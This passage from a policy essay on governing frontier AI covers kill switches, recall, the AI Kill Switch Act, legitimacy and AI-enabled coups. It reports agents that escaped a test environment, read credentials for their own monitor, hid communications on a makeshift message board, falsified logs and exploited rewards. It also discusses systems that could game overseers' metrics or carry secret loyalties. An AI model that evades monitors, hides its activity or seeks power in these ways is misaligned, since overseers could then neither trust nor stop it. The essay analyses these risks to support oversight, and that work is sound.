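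A model's own willingness to be stopped, the original technical meaning of "corrigibility", is a separate matter. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened to public comment on September 14, 2026, would forbid the company's models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the draft is meant to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's published rules for its models also forbid resisting shutdown.

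It is valuable for a model to accept shutdown because a capable model that resisted might disable the switch. But a written rule doesn't show that training has made a model obey it, and a model that can detect a test may accept shutdown during the test and resist it elsewhere. Even a model that always accepts shutdown will keep running if nobody tells it to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues call Microsoft's rule the right one for the machine, but the rule doesn't specify who holds the switch or who decides to use it.

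Developers should therefore build the off switch as if the model might resist, and keep the controls where no agent can reach them. OpenAI failed to keep its controls out of reach in July. Constantin reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had earlier raised an alert about the agents.

### Four chances to intervene

A regulator could intervene before training, before release, during an emergency, or afterwards by recalling a model. Waiting gives the regulator better evidence but also allows more time for harm.

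| Power | Evidence available | Model used only inside the company | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Plans, security and results from earlier models | Covered | Covered, since no weights exist yet |
| Approval before release | Tests of the finished model | Not covered | Last chance to keep the weights private |
| Emergency shutdown | Signs of an incident | Covered only if the law extends to internal use | Reaches only copies on known servers |
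| Recall | Defects or harm found in use | Nothing to recall | Fails for copies people have downloaded |

**Approval before training** comes before anyone can steal or use the model. The approver cannot test the model yet, but can check the security of the developer's servers, the test environment and any unfinished work on the previous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt" and want each developer to publish in advance what it must complete before taking the next major step. For example, if a model escaped its test environment and nobody knew why, the rule could delay its successor's training.

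The proposed rules would eventually give an outside supervisor the authority to halt large training runs, releases of models above a stated capability level, and the use of agents outside an isolated test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. A developer that accepted such halts alone could fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer, so the rules on halting would take effect only after a set number of developers had agreed to them.

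Having the authority does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

**Approval before release** is the power Amodei wants government to have, and the one most familiar from the regulation of aircraft and drugs. Examiners can test a finished model instead of guessing what it will be able to do. But the developer has already paid for the training and wants to earn the money back, so a refusal costs much more than it would have earlier.

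**Emergency shutdown** is technically simple when a model runs only on servers its developer controls. The United States came close to one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls on that model and Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

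The episode showed that government could get a model switched off quickly, but only by using a law written for trade. Representative Lieu, a California Democrat, objects that there were no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

**Recall** is a lasting withdrawal, usually until the maker has fixed the product. The FDA can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorisation, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer can recall a hosted model faster than a carmaker can recall cars, because it does not need to find every owner. It is harder to protect a hospital or power company that depends on the model. A workable recall needs a replacement, such as an earlier version that the developer has kept ready.

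### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, to replace this kind of improvisation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, shut it down entirely or cut off particular users. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering AI systems to others, if developing those systems took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

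The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then verify that it had.

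A company could ask the department within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Making companies obey before they can contest an order makes sense when an agent can do serious damage in hours. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, which makes the power easier for a government to abuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow only a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend.

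Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The government can act on these last three before anyone is hurt.

However, the Secretary could not order a shutdown solely because a model had a dangerous capability, even if tests showed that it could give expert help with a biological weapon. The company would also have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, which is far too long if the aim is to stop the incident while it is happening.

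The penalties are much larger than California's. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, average daily revenue is

$10 billion / 365 ≈ $27 million.

If an order covered all of a company's products, the lost revenue could exceed the fine, though a shutdown would also save some running costs. For a single model that brought in $5 million a day, obeying would be much cheaper than paying the fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, so a company could not count on being able to pay the fine and continue.

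### Changes agreed in advance

Approving a model once is of limited use if its developer changes it every few weeks. The FDA handles this for medical devices that use AI with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

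Suppose a program finds lung nodules in medical scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated program still finds at least 95% of the nodules in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If an update failed this test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer would also need the FDA's approval before adding a new use, such as diagnosing heart disease.

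This works because the device has a narrow purpose and a right answer to test against. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and further training may give it abilities that nobody listed. When Rost examined the FDA's arrangements, the agency had authorised no devices based on generative AI, so even in medicine there was no example of such a plan for this kind of model.

The idea still suits routine changes to frontier models, such as better filters, security repairs or a cheaper version with the same abilities. Making developers wait months for permission to repair a safeguard would make models less safe. A plan could allow such updates if the model stayed below every capability threshold when retested. It could require a full review before the developer added powerful tools, gave the model more autonomy or trained it much further.

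The limits on updates would have to be measured against the version the regulator originally approved. If each update could raise a model's score on a test of hacking ability by 5% over the previous version, ten permitted updates could raise it by 63%, since 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63. Together, they could take the model past a threshold that the regulator would not have let it cross in a single update.

A plan could also specify what evidence will lead the developer to reverse a change, which earlier version it will restore, and how quickly. This may be the most useful part of the idea for frontier developers, because it does not require predicting what a new model will be able to do.

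### Open-weight models

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a carmaker unable to recall its cars was not in control when it sold them. By that standard, a developer gives up control of an open-weight model when it publishes the weights. There is also no single company where a supervisor could be based.

The Kill Switch Act does not solve the problem of shutting down open-weight models. It is written for companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, although the agency would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions. Even if the agency extended the rules to open-weight developers, those developers could not carry out an order to shut down copies they do not hold.

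A regulator therefore has to decide before a model's weights are published, and could treat hosted access and publication as separate steps. A developer might host the model for six months first, so that people could find problems while the developer could still withdraw it. This trial would not show what people can do once they have the weights and can train the safeguards away, so testers would need to try that themselves before publication.

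Open-weight models can't be recalled once they are released, which makes them hard to govern but is also part of their appeal. A hospital running one on its own computers would have kept its service through the June suspension, when customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost theirs. No rule can fully preserve that independence and also guarantee a recall. A sensible compromise is to leave most open-weight releases unrestricted and require approval only above a capability threshold, where a mistake could cause mass casualties.

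### Models used only inside the company

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the intrusion at Hugging Face involved two OpenAI models and that the main driver was an unreleased research model. No release rule would have covered that model. A strict release rule could even make matters worse if a developer responded by keeping its most dangerous models for internal use, where they could still write software, conduct research and attack other people's systems.

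It is unclear whether the Kill Switch Act would cover such a model. The bill applies to companies that offer AI systems to others, as OpenAI does. It defines the technology only by the cost of the computing power, so these companies' duties might extend to their unreleased models. The bill would not cover a developer that offered no AI systems to others.

The bill also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being trained and evaluated when they got out, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

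Requiring approval before every internal use would be unworkable, because developers constantly try out unfinished models. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stop on letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, which suggests a better trigger. A regulator could require approval when a developer first lets a model above a capability threshold operate this way, whether or not the developer intends to sell it.

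### The warnings OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before the breach in July. In May, they were already probing Hugging Face's site for weaknesses, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports. That month, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and communicating through an improvised message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. Sabin reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

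Under the definition of control, detection partly worked, and the staff evidently could have halted the evaluation, but they did not realise how serious the signs were. A government kill switch would not have helped, because the government did not know there was anything to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The agents' behavior was also hard to reverse. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents made a new one within days of evaluations restarting. This was partly a result of training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by exploiting their environment, which can reinforce the habit. Deleting a message board does not remove that habit, so the developer may have to correct the rewards and retrain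 the model, or return to a version from before the problem.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, made the incident the subject of its first brief. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* uses "loss of control" to mean any situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be.

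Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a technical problem with the model. In their view, this draws attention away from corporate liability, a remedy that already exists. The June 27 decision supports their objection, because people with the relevant information let the evaluation continue.

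The disagreement is narrow, because the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, also gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel worries more that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better management would probably have prevented the July breach, but it would be less reliable against agents that understood the safeguards and planned around them.

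One remedy is to set the conditions for stopping in advance, as stock exchanges do when they suspend trading after prices move by a set amount. A developer could automatically pause any evaluation in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, so that on-call staff don't have to justify stopping it. The evaluation would resume only after a named senior person had explained in writing why that is safe.

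The time lost to false alarms could be modest. If a developer ran 1,000 evaluations a month and wrongly paused 2% of them for four hours each, it would lose 80 hours of running time across 20 evaluations. A trigger that reacted to vaguer signs would cause many more false alarms, and staff might start approving restarts without investigating. The trigger also needs accurate records. The agents in July falsified their own activity logs, so a system the agents cannot alter has to keep the logs and carry out the pause.

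## Legitimacy and limits on concentrated power

When the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company suspended both for every customer. The department may well have been right about the danger, but people could still challenge its legitimacy, or right to decide, by arguing that nobody had given it the job of choosing which models the world may use. They could also object that the department might do the same again for a bad reason. This is a concern about domination, which occurs when someone holds unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives.

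A regime can have legitimacy without limits on its power, and vice versa. A government that reads everyone's messages without oversight may have won office fairly, but its power is unchecked. A small developer that courts and competitors constrain dominates nobody, but it still has no right to decide how much pandemic risk the public should bear.

### Three accounts of the right to decide

An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) draw this distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* and focus on the normative sense. A legitimate body's rules give people a reason to comply even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. If such a body orders an AI developer to halt its work, the developer should comply even if it thinks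 the halt is unnecessary, and argue later. The body need not be perfectly just, because people disagree too much about justice to support any institution if that were the requirement.

On one account, the right to decide comes from a democratic process in which everyone has an equal say. People who disagree about how much danger to accept in return for new medicines can still agree that a vote is a fair way to settle it. But a majority can vote for something unjust, and a vote in California gives no say to people in Azerbaijan.

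The philosopher John Rawls instead judged political power by the reasons behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that he considered power legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse "in the light of their common human reason". Officials must therefore justify basic decisions without relying on a particular religion or philosophy of life. They could argue that a model would make a deadly pandemic more likely, but not that humanity is destined to merge with machines. Rawls applied the requirement to constitutional matters and basic justice, which arguably include who may expose the public to catastrophe. Defining "reasonable" is difficult because a broad definition leaves few decisions that everyone could endorse, while a narrow one excludes many of the people who disagree.

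Buchanan and Keohane's account gives more weight to results. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which cannot hold worldwide elections. In their view, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more fully it avoids persistent serious injustice, provides benefits that no feasible alternative would significantly exceed, and follows its stated procedures and goals.

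They require more than good results, however. They presume that such a body also needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the terms of its accountability, including whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable to its biggest donors, but that accountability did little for the people its rules affected.

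### A company that writes its own safety rules

Nobody elected the frontier developers, and their customers' choices are a poor substitute for votes, since an AI-enabled pandemic would also kill people who had never bought anything from an AI company. SB 53 gives the companies' safety frameworks some democratic backing, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so voters have had almost no influence over the most important decision.

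A company does somewhat better on Rawls's account, because it has to publish its framework and justify any changes. Some of its reasons will be acceptable to anyone. "Our rivals will release their models anyway" is harder to defend, because although it may persuade shareholders, someone exposed to the risk could reasonably answer that the rivals should stop too.

The best argument for company control is that the developer learns of a model's abilities and failures first, and can act before a dangerous ability spreads. Wang (2026) sets out this argument in *Final Authority in AI Governance* but warns of "authority without consequence", because the developer does not bear the full consequences of how others use its model. Wang wants the businesses that use AI to have the final say over particular actions, and promotes his own control method for this. But he accepts that dangerous capabilities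 justify strong controls by the developer.

Superior knowledge does not settle who should exercise those controls. Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best has the right to give orders. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a company's rules may deserve support while no competent regulator exists. The company's claim to that support weakens once a better alternative becomes feasible, and it would weaken further if the company loosened its framework whenever a new model was about to breach it.

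### An expert agency that no voter chose

An agency that could block releases would start with a stronger claim to legitimacy, because elected legislators would have created it. But Buchanan and Keohane warn that officials make many decisions that no voter or legislator has considered, and that after enough delegation the public's influence becomes "merely nominal". A statute that told an agency to prevent "unacceptable" risks would let the agency decide which risks those are, as SB 53 lets companies do.

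Congress could keep more control by setting the acceptable level of risk itself, or by voting on a figure the agency proposes. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers his mandatory tests would cover. He also calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which an agency with a vague mandate could easily hide.

The agency would also have to give reasons for its decisions. American regulators often publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest that international bodies adapt this procedure. An AI agency could use it to set thresholds and testing standards. It would have to withhold some of its evidence on how a model helps people build weapons, but it could publish its conclusion and let outside experts with security clearance challenge that evidence.

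Such an agency might still answer to the wrong people. If only developers can afford to comment on technical proposals, it will hear mostly from the companies it regulates. An American agency's decisions would also affect foreigners, who cannot vote in the United States. Accepting complaints from abroad would make their interests harder to ignore but would give them no real control. Even so, an agency has a better claim to govern AI than a company does, because voters can change its mandate through their legislators.

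### A kind master is still a master

The idea of non-domination comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, its leading modern defender, describes freedom in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". He had earlier defined people as free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*).

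The standard example is a group of slaves whose kindly master mostly leaves them alone. Republicans consider them unfree because they do as they wish only with the permission of a master who could start whipping them tomorrow. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered, these slaves would be largely free, and one who learned to keep the master in a good mood would become freer still, which republicans find absurd. Pettit sees a modern parallel in an employer whom the law allows to dismiss staff at will.

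Critics have replied since the eighteenth century that people really want security against interference, and that a reliably kind master would provide it. Republican theorists answer that a kinder master is still a master, and that his slaves become freer only if he has less power over them or they depend on him less. Even someone who rejects this definition of freedom has a practical reason to care about unchecked power, because executives leave, companies change owners and governments lose elections, and the next holder of the power may be less kind.

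Power dominates only when it is arbitrary, which here means uncontrolled. Some republican theorists think power is controlled when effective rules that everyone knows constrain it, while others require control by the people it affects. Pettit gives the example of a woman who hands a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. He can refuse her the key, but only on her own instructions. Similarly, the US Federal Reserve has wide discretion, but it need not dominate anyone as long as it has to answer for its goals and methods.

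### Developers, governments and the people inside them

A hospital that relies on a hosted model is exposed to its developer's decisions about price, access and updates. Competitors and open-weight models reduce this dependence, but they don't remove another danger described in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally. Developers may acquire abilities associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that are supposed to restrain states. A company that could break into most computer networks would have power over people who had never used its products. Its promise not to do so would give them little protection if the company could rewrite it.

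Amodei doubts that it is safe to leave AI entirely to either companies or governments. He wants AI companies to have more separation of powers than businesses usually do, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. Such a trust can check executives but gives the public no control, and Amodei thinks the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

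A state strong enough to protect people from private domination can also dominate them. A regulator with the power to halt a dangerous model could use that power to threaten a developer whose owner supports the opposition. Fixed criteria, written reasons, quick appeals and expiry dates make this harder, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry dates.

Checks on an organisation may also fail to constrain a few people inside it. A company could obey its regulator while three executives gave secret instructions to its best internal model. A defence ministry could answer to parliament while one official controlled which commands its drones accepted. A governance regime therefore has to establish which individuals can instruct the most capable systems, who else sees those instructions, and who can block them.

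### Seizing power without many helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could allow a small group to take over a country. They start from the fact that power has always required cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to help or warn others.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each member of a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is

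0.99^500 ≈ 0.007 for 500 people, and 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90 for ten.

The need for cooperation limits power, but it has never done so reliably, because people watch what others do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians could lose control of the state's AI systems, draws on research showing that signs of who is in control and who has support influence military units. An army may therefore give way to a small group that looks certain to win.

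Davidson and his co-authors then argue that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a leader needs. It is easier to imagine AI replacing analysts and administrators than soldiers, because holding a country takes physical force. Before AI could replace soldiers, armed forces would have to buy large numbers of autonomous weapons and remove people from the chain of command. A country can decline to do this, although fear of a rival's automated army might push it to go ahead. AI could carry out cyberattacks, surveillance and propaganda without such weapons.

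The argument also requires that only a few people control the AI, which could happen in three ways:

- Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law.
- Someone could give models a secret loyalty before other people, including the armed forces, adopt them.
- A few people at a developer or in government could have exclusive access to systems far more capable than anyone else's.

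Secret loyalties may be hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built models with such loyalties and found that outside audits seldom detected them, but checks on the training data reliably caught the tampering.

One objection is that other companies and governments would also have capable AI and could use it to resist. This is reassuring if several projects are at a similar level, but less so if one gets far ahead by automating its own research. Another objection is that plotters would have to trust their AI, and a system willing to overthrow a government might not stay obedient to them. This could deter a careful plotter, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

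The argument shows one way a coup could become easier, but not how likely one is. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers gradual consolidation of power more plausible. A president could, for example, replace retiring officials with AI systems that never object, and every step might be legal. Power could even shift without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that governments may come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations.

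Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards based on the three routes to control. Developers should train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including heads of state and the developer's own executives. They should audit models for secret loyalties, protect them against tampering and keep records of how staff use them. Several bodies should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage.

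Spreading access resembles the old practice of dividing armed forces so that no one commander controls them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that the computing equivalent works only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. If the army, the courts and the legislature all relied on one company's models, a few of its employees might be able to disable all three at once, so having separate organisations would provide less protection than it seemed to.

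### Limits on weapons and surveillance

Amodei also fears that AI could suddenly give a government great power while bypassing democratic oversight. Professional soldiers are more likely than an automated drone army to object to an illegal order. He therefore wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal panel could hold an off switch, or designers could train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority.

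This would restore some of the ability to refuse orders that automation removes. But courts are slow, and a weapon trained to recognise legitimate authority could misidentify the lawful government when two sides claimed to be it. Amodei's proposed ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically, including in law enforcement, would be easier to apply because any such use would be a violation. But he accepts that democracies may need these weapons against foreign enemies, so the ban would still have to restrain whoever controlled them.

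On surveillance, he wants to close a gap in American law that lets government buy data people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Lack of staff used to limit what agencies could do with such data. If an analyst needed one day to piece together a person's life, covering a million people in a year of 250 working days would take

1,000,000 / 250 = 4,000 analysts.

AI could do most of that work, so a legal limit would have to replace the practical one. Closing the gap would not affect data that the government collects itself.

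Amodei's remaining proposal is that people and organisations facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that action. AI companies would gain business from such a right, but it would also help people contest power, which non-domination requires. Lawmakers would have to decide who pays and what happens when the government's model is classified. They could prohibit the government from using a model in a case if the other side cannot have an equivalent.

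### Authority beyond human understanding

People can use these protections only if they can recognise an abuse of power. To test what happens when they cannot, Rost imagines a superintelligent system that governs one limited area, such as monitoring catastrophic risks. The system tries to do its job, people have the authority to override it, and its mandate expires unless they periodically renew it.

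Rost argues that even this system would fail Rawls's test, because citizens could not assess its reasons. Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it, which better disclosure or research might fix. It is incomprehensible when no human could follow it even with full access. The COMPAS sentencing tool was merely opaque. A superintelligent system could perhaps restrict itself to reasoning that people can follow, but it would then lose much of the advantage it was given authority for.

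People already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Few patients could check a surgeon's decisions, and few voters understand a central bank's models. The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" explains why this can be legitimate. On this view, an authority is justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. They can learn this from its track record without understanding how it reaches its decisions.

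Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority, but it requires people to judge the results independently. Suppose the system takes charge of preventing pandemics, and ten years pass without one. If the yearly chance of a severe pandemic would otherwise have been 1 in 30, the chance of ten quiet years without the system's help would have been

(29/30)^10 ≈ 0.71.

The clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the system had done any good. A human health agency has the same problem, but other epidemiologists can examine its methods.

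The comparison with human experts also doesn't hold if the system can influence the measures people use to judge it. A system far more capable than its overseers could predict how they would assess it and score well without producing good results. People might even need its help to tell whether the scores still measured what they cared about. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can check outcomes, and having several systems check one another. The second safeguard would fail if the systems shared a flaw or cooperated against their overseers.

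Critics could say that Rost's method assumes its conclusion, because democratic theories of legitimacy presuppose that people can understand the reasons for decisions. Rost replies that applying the same framework to existing institutions produces mixed verdicts, not uniform condemnation. This only partly answers the objection, since none of those institutions is beyond human understanding. Someone who cares only about results could also drop Rawls's requirement. Rost's more persuasive point is that they would still need an independent way to measure those results.

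A milder version of the problem could arise much sooner, if a regulator's staff approved an AI system's recommendations without being able to evaluate them. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that COMPAS risk scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. A regulator could adopt the same rule for AI advice, but it would have little effect if officials never had grounds to disagree. The regulator could check whether they do by having a second team decide a sample of cases before seeing the AI's recommendations.

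## Benefits, costs and how they are shared

A regime can be safe, accountable and legitimate and still impose burdens that outweigh its benefits or fall on the wrong people. The criteria of efficiency and allocation cover these failings.

Efficiency is about total benefits and costs. Bostrom and colleagues use the economists' definition, by which an outcome is inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. A regulation's costs include the benefits that people lose or receive late because of it, as well as the money companies spend on complying. Allocation is about who gains, who loses and who pays.

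Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits to customers in rich countries, while criminals using it would do $1 billion in damage to hospitals in poor ones. A rule that allows the release does well on efficiency, with a net gain of $9 billion, but badly on allocation, because the hospitals bear all the damage and get none of the benefit. A ban would protect the hospitals but forgo the $9 billion net gain. Allowing the release and making the developer compensate the hospitals would do well on both criteria, if someone could collect the money and deliver it.

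### The case against heavy regulation

Regulators know less about AI than the companies they regulate, so they may demand the wrong precautions. Amodei wants binding rules but has seen this problem in Anthropic's own voluntary framework. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up most of its compliance effort (he gives 95% as an illustration), while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A useless requirement may last for years in a statute, which is harder to change than a company's own list.

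Delay can also cost lives when a product is useful. Suppose a model would help doctors save 12,000 people a year, and a safety review holds it back for three months. The review costs 3,000 lives, and nobody will ever know whose they were. Counting only deaths, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by more than

3,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.3 percentage points.

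If the chance was 1 in 10,000 before the review, waiting for the review would lead to 30 times as many deaths as it could prevent. If the chance was 1 in 100 and the review halved it, the review would save 5,000 lives on average and be worth the wait. Waiting also leads to fewer deaths if last year's model already saves most of the 12,000, because the review then delays only the improvement.

Other regulation may delay AI's benefits longer than AI regulation does. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he fears that AI will overload it with new candidates. Cutting a year from that process would save four times as much time as abolishing a three-month review of the AI model that helped discover the drug.

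Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, argues in the Hoover Institution working paper *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that AI's benefits make restraint politically fragile. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which most countries could give up without losing anything their citizens used. Restraining AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug development, and he doubts that any administration could sustain that. He thinks safety tests before release are unlikely to work, because models have too many uses and change too fast. Restrictions would also bind open societies more than secretive ones, which could ignore them undetected.

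Koonin still wants developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, test findings and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. That body could require a developer to fix problems before they became public crises. This is closer to Amodei's position than it sounds, because an official who can require a fix can usually delay a release until the problem is fixed. Koonin's point about foreign rivals is a good reason to keep delays short. It is a weaker argument against rules that prevent accidents at American companies, such as agents escaping from a test environment, because those rules make people safer whatever other countries do.

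### What compliance costs

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a draft of Europe's AI Act would cost makers of general-purpose models. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for several months of testing, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

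| Computing power used in training (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, which was campaigning for stricter rules, concluded that the compliance costs were negligible. However, its figures support the critics on one point. From the smallest model to the largest, investment rises about 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles, so the cost relative to investment is 19 times as high for the smallest model.

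Other forecasts are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it is of little use for estimating frontier developers' costs.

American forecasts are no more reliable. The US Commerce Department once proposed a quarterly reporting rule for advanced models and estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, cites a government review which found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. He also shows why small firms may pay more for the same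 work. California assumed that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours of staff time at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. A business that had to hire a consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760.

All of these figures are forecasts. No company appears to have published what it spends to comply with a law such as SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026.

For the largest developers, delayed releases probably matter more than compliance spending. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. Compliance spending of $100 million a year would be about 0.15% of that. Each month's delay to a model that would bring in a tenth of that revenue would postpone about $540 million in sales.

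### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, combined these objections in a public dispute with Amodei in August 2026. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. He said Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. He called the agency it wants "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues for model approval and an advantage for China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

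Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) mostly sides with Amodei. Food safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains than for family businesses, Kahn writes, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. China also has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But restaurants do not need a regulator's approval for each new dish, so the restaurant comparison does not answer the complaint about queues.

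The length of a review queue depends on how many developers the rule covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies. If eight companies each released four models a year, an agency would have 32 models to review. A team that needed six weeks per model could review about eight a year, so four teams could keep up. If the rule covered 80 companies releasing models at the same rate, the agency would need 40 teams, and Sacks's queues would be much more likely.

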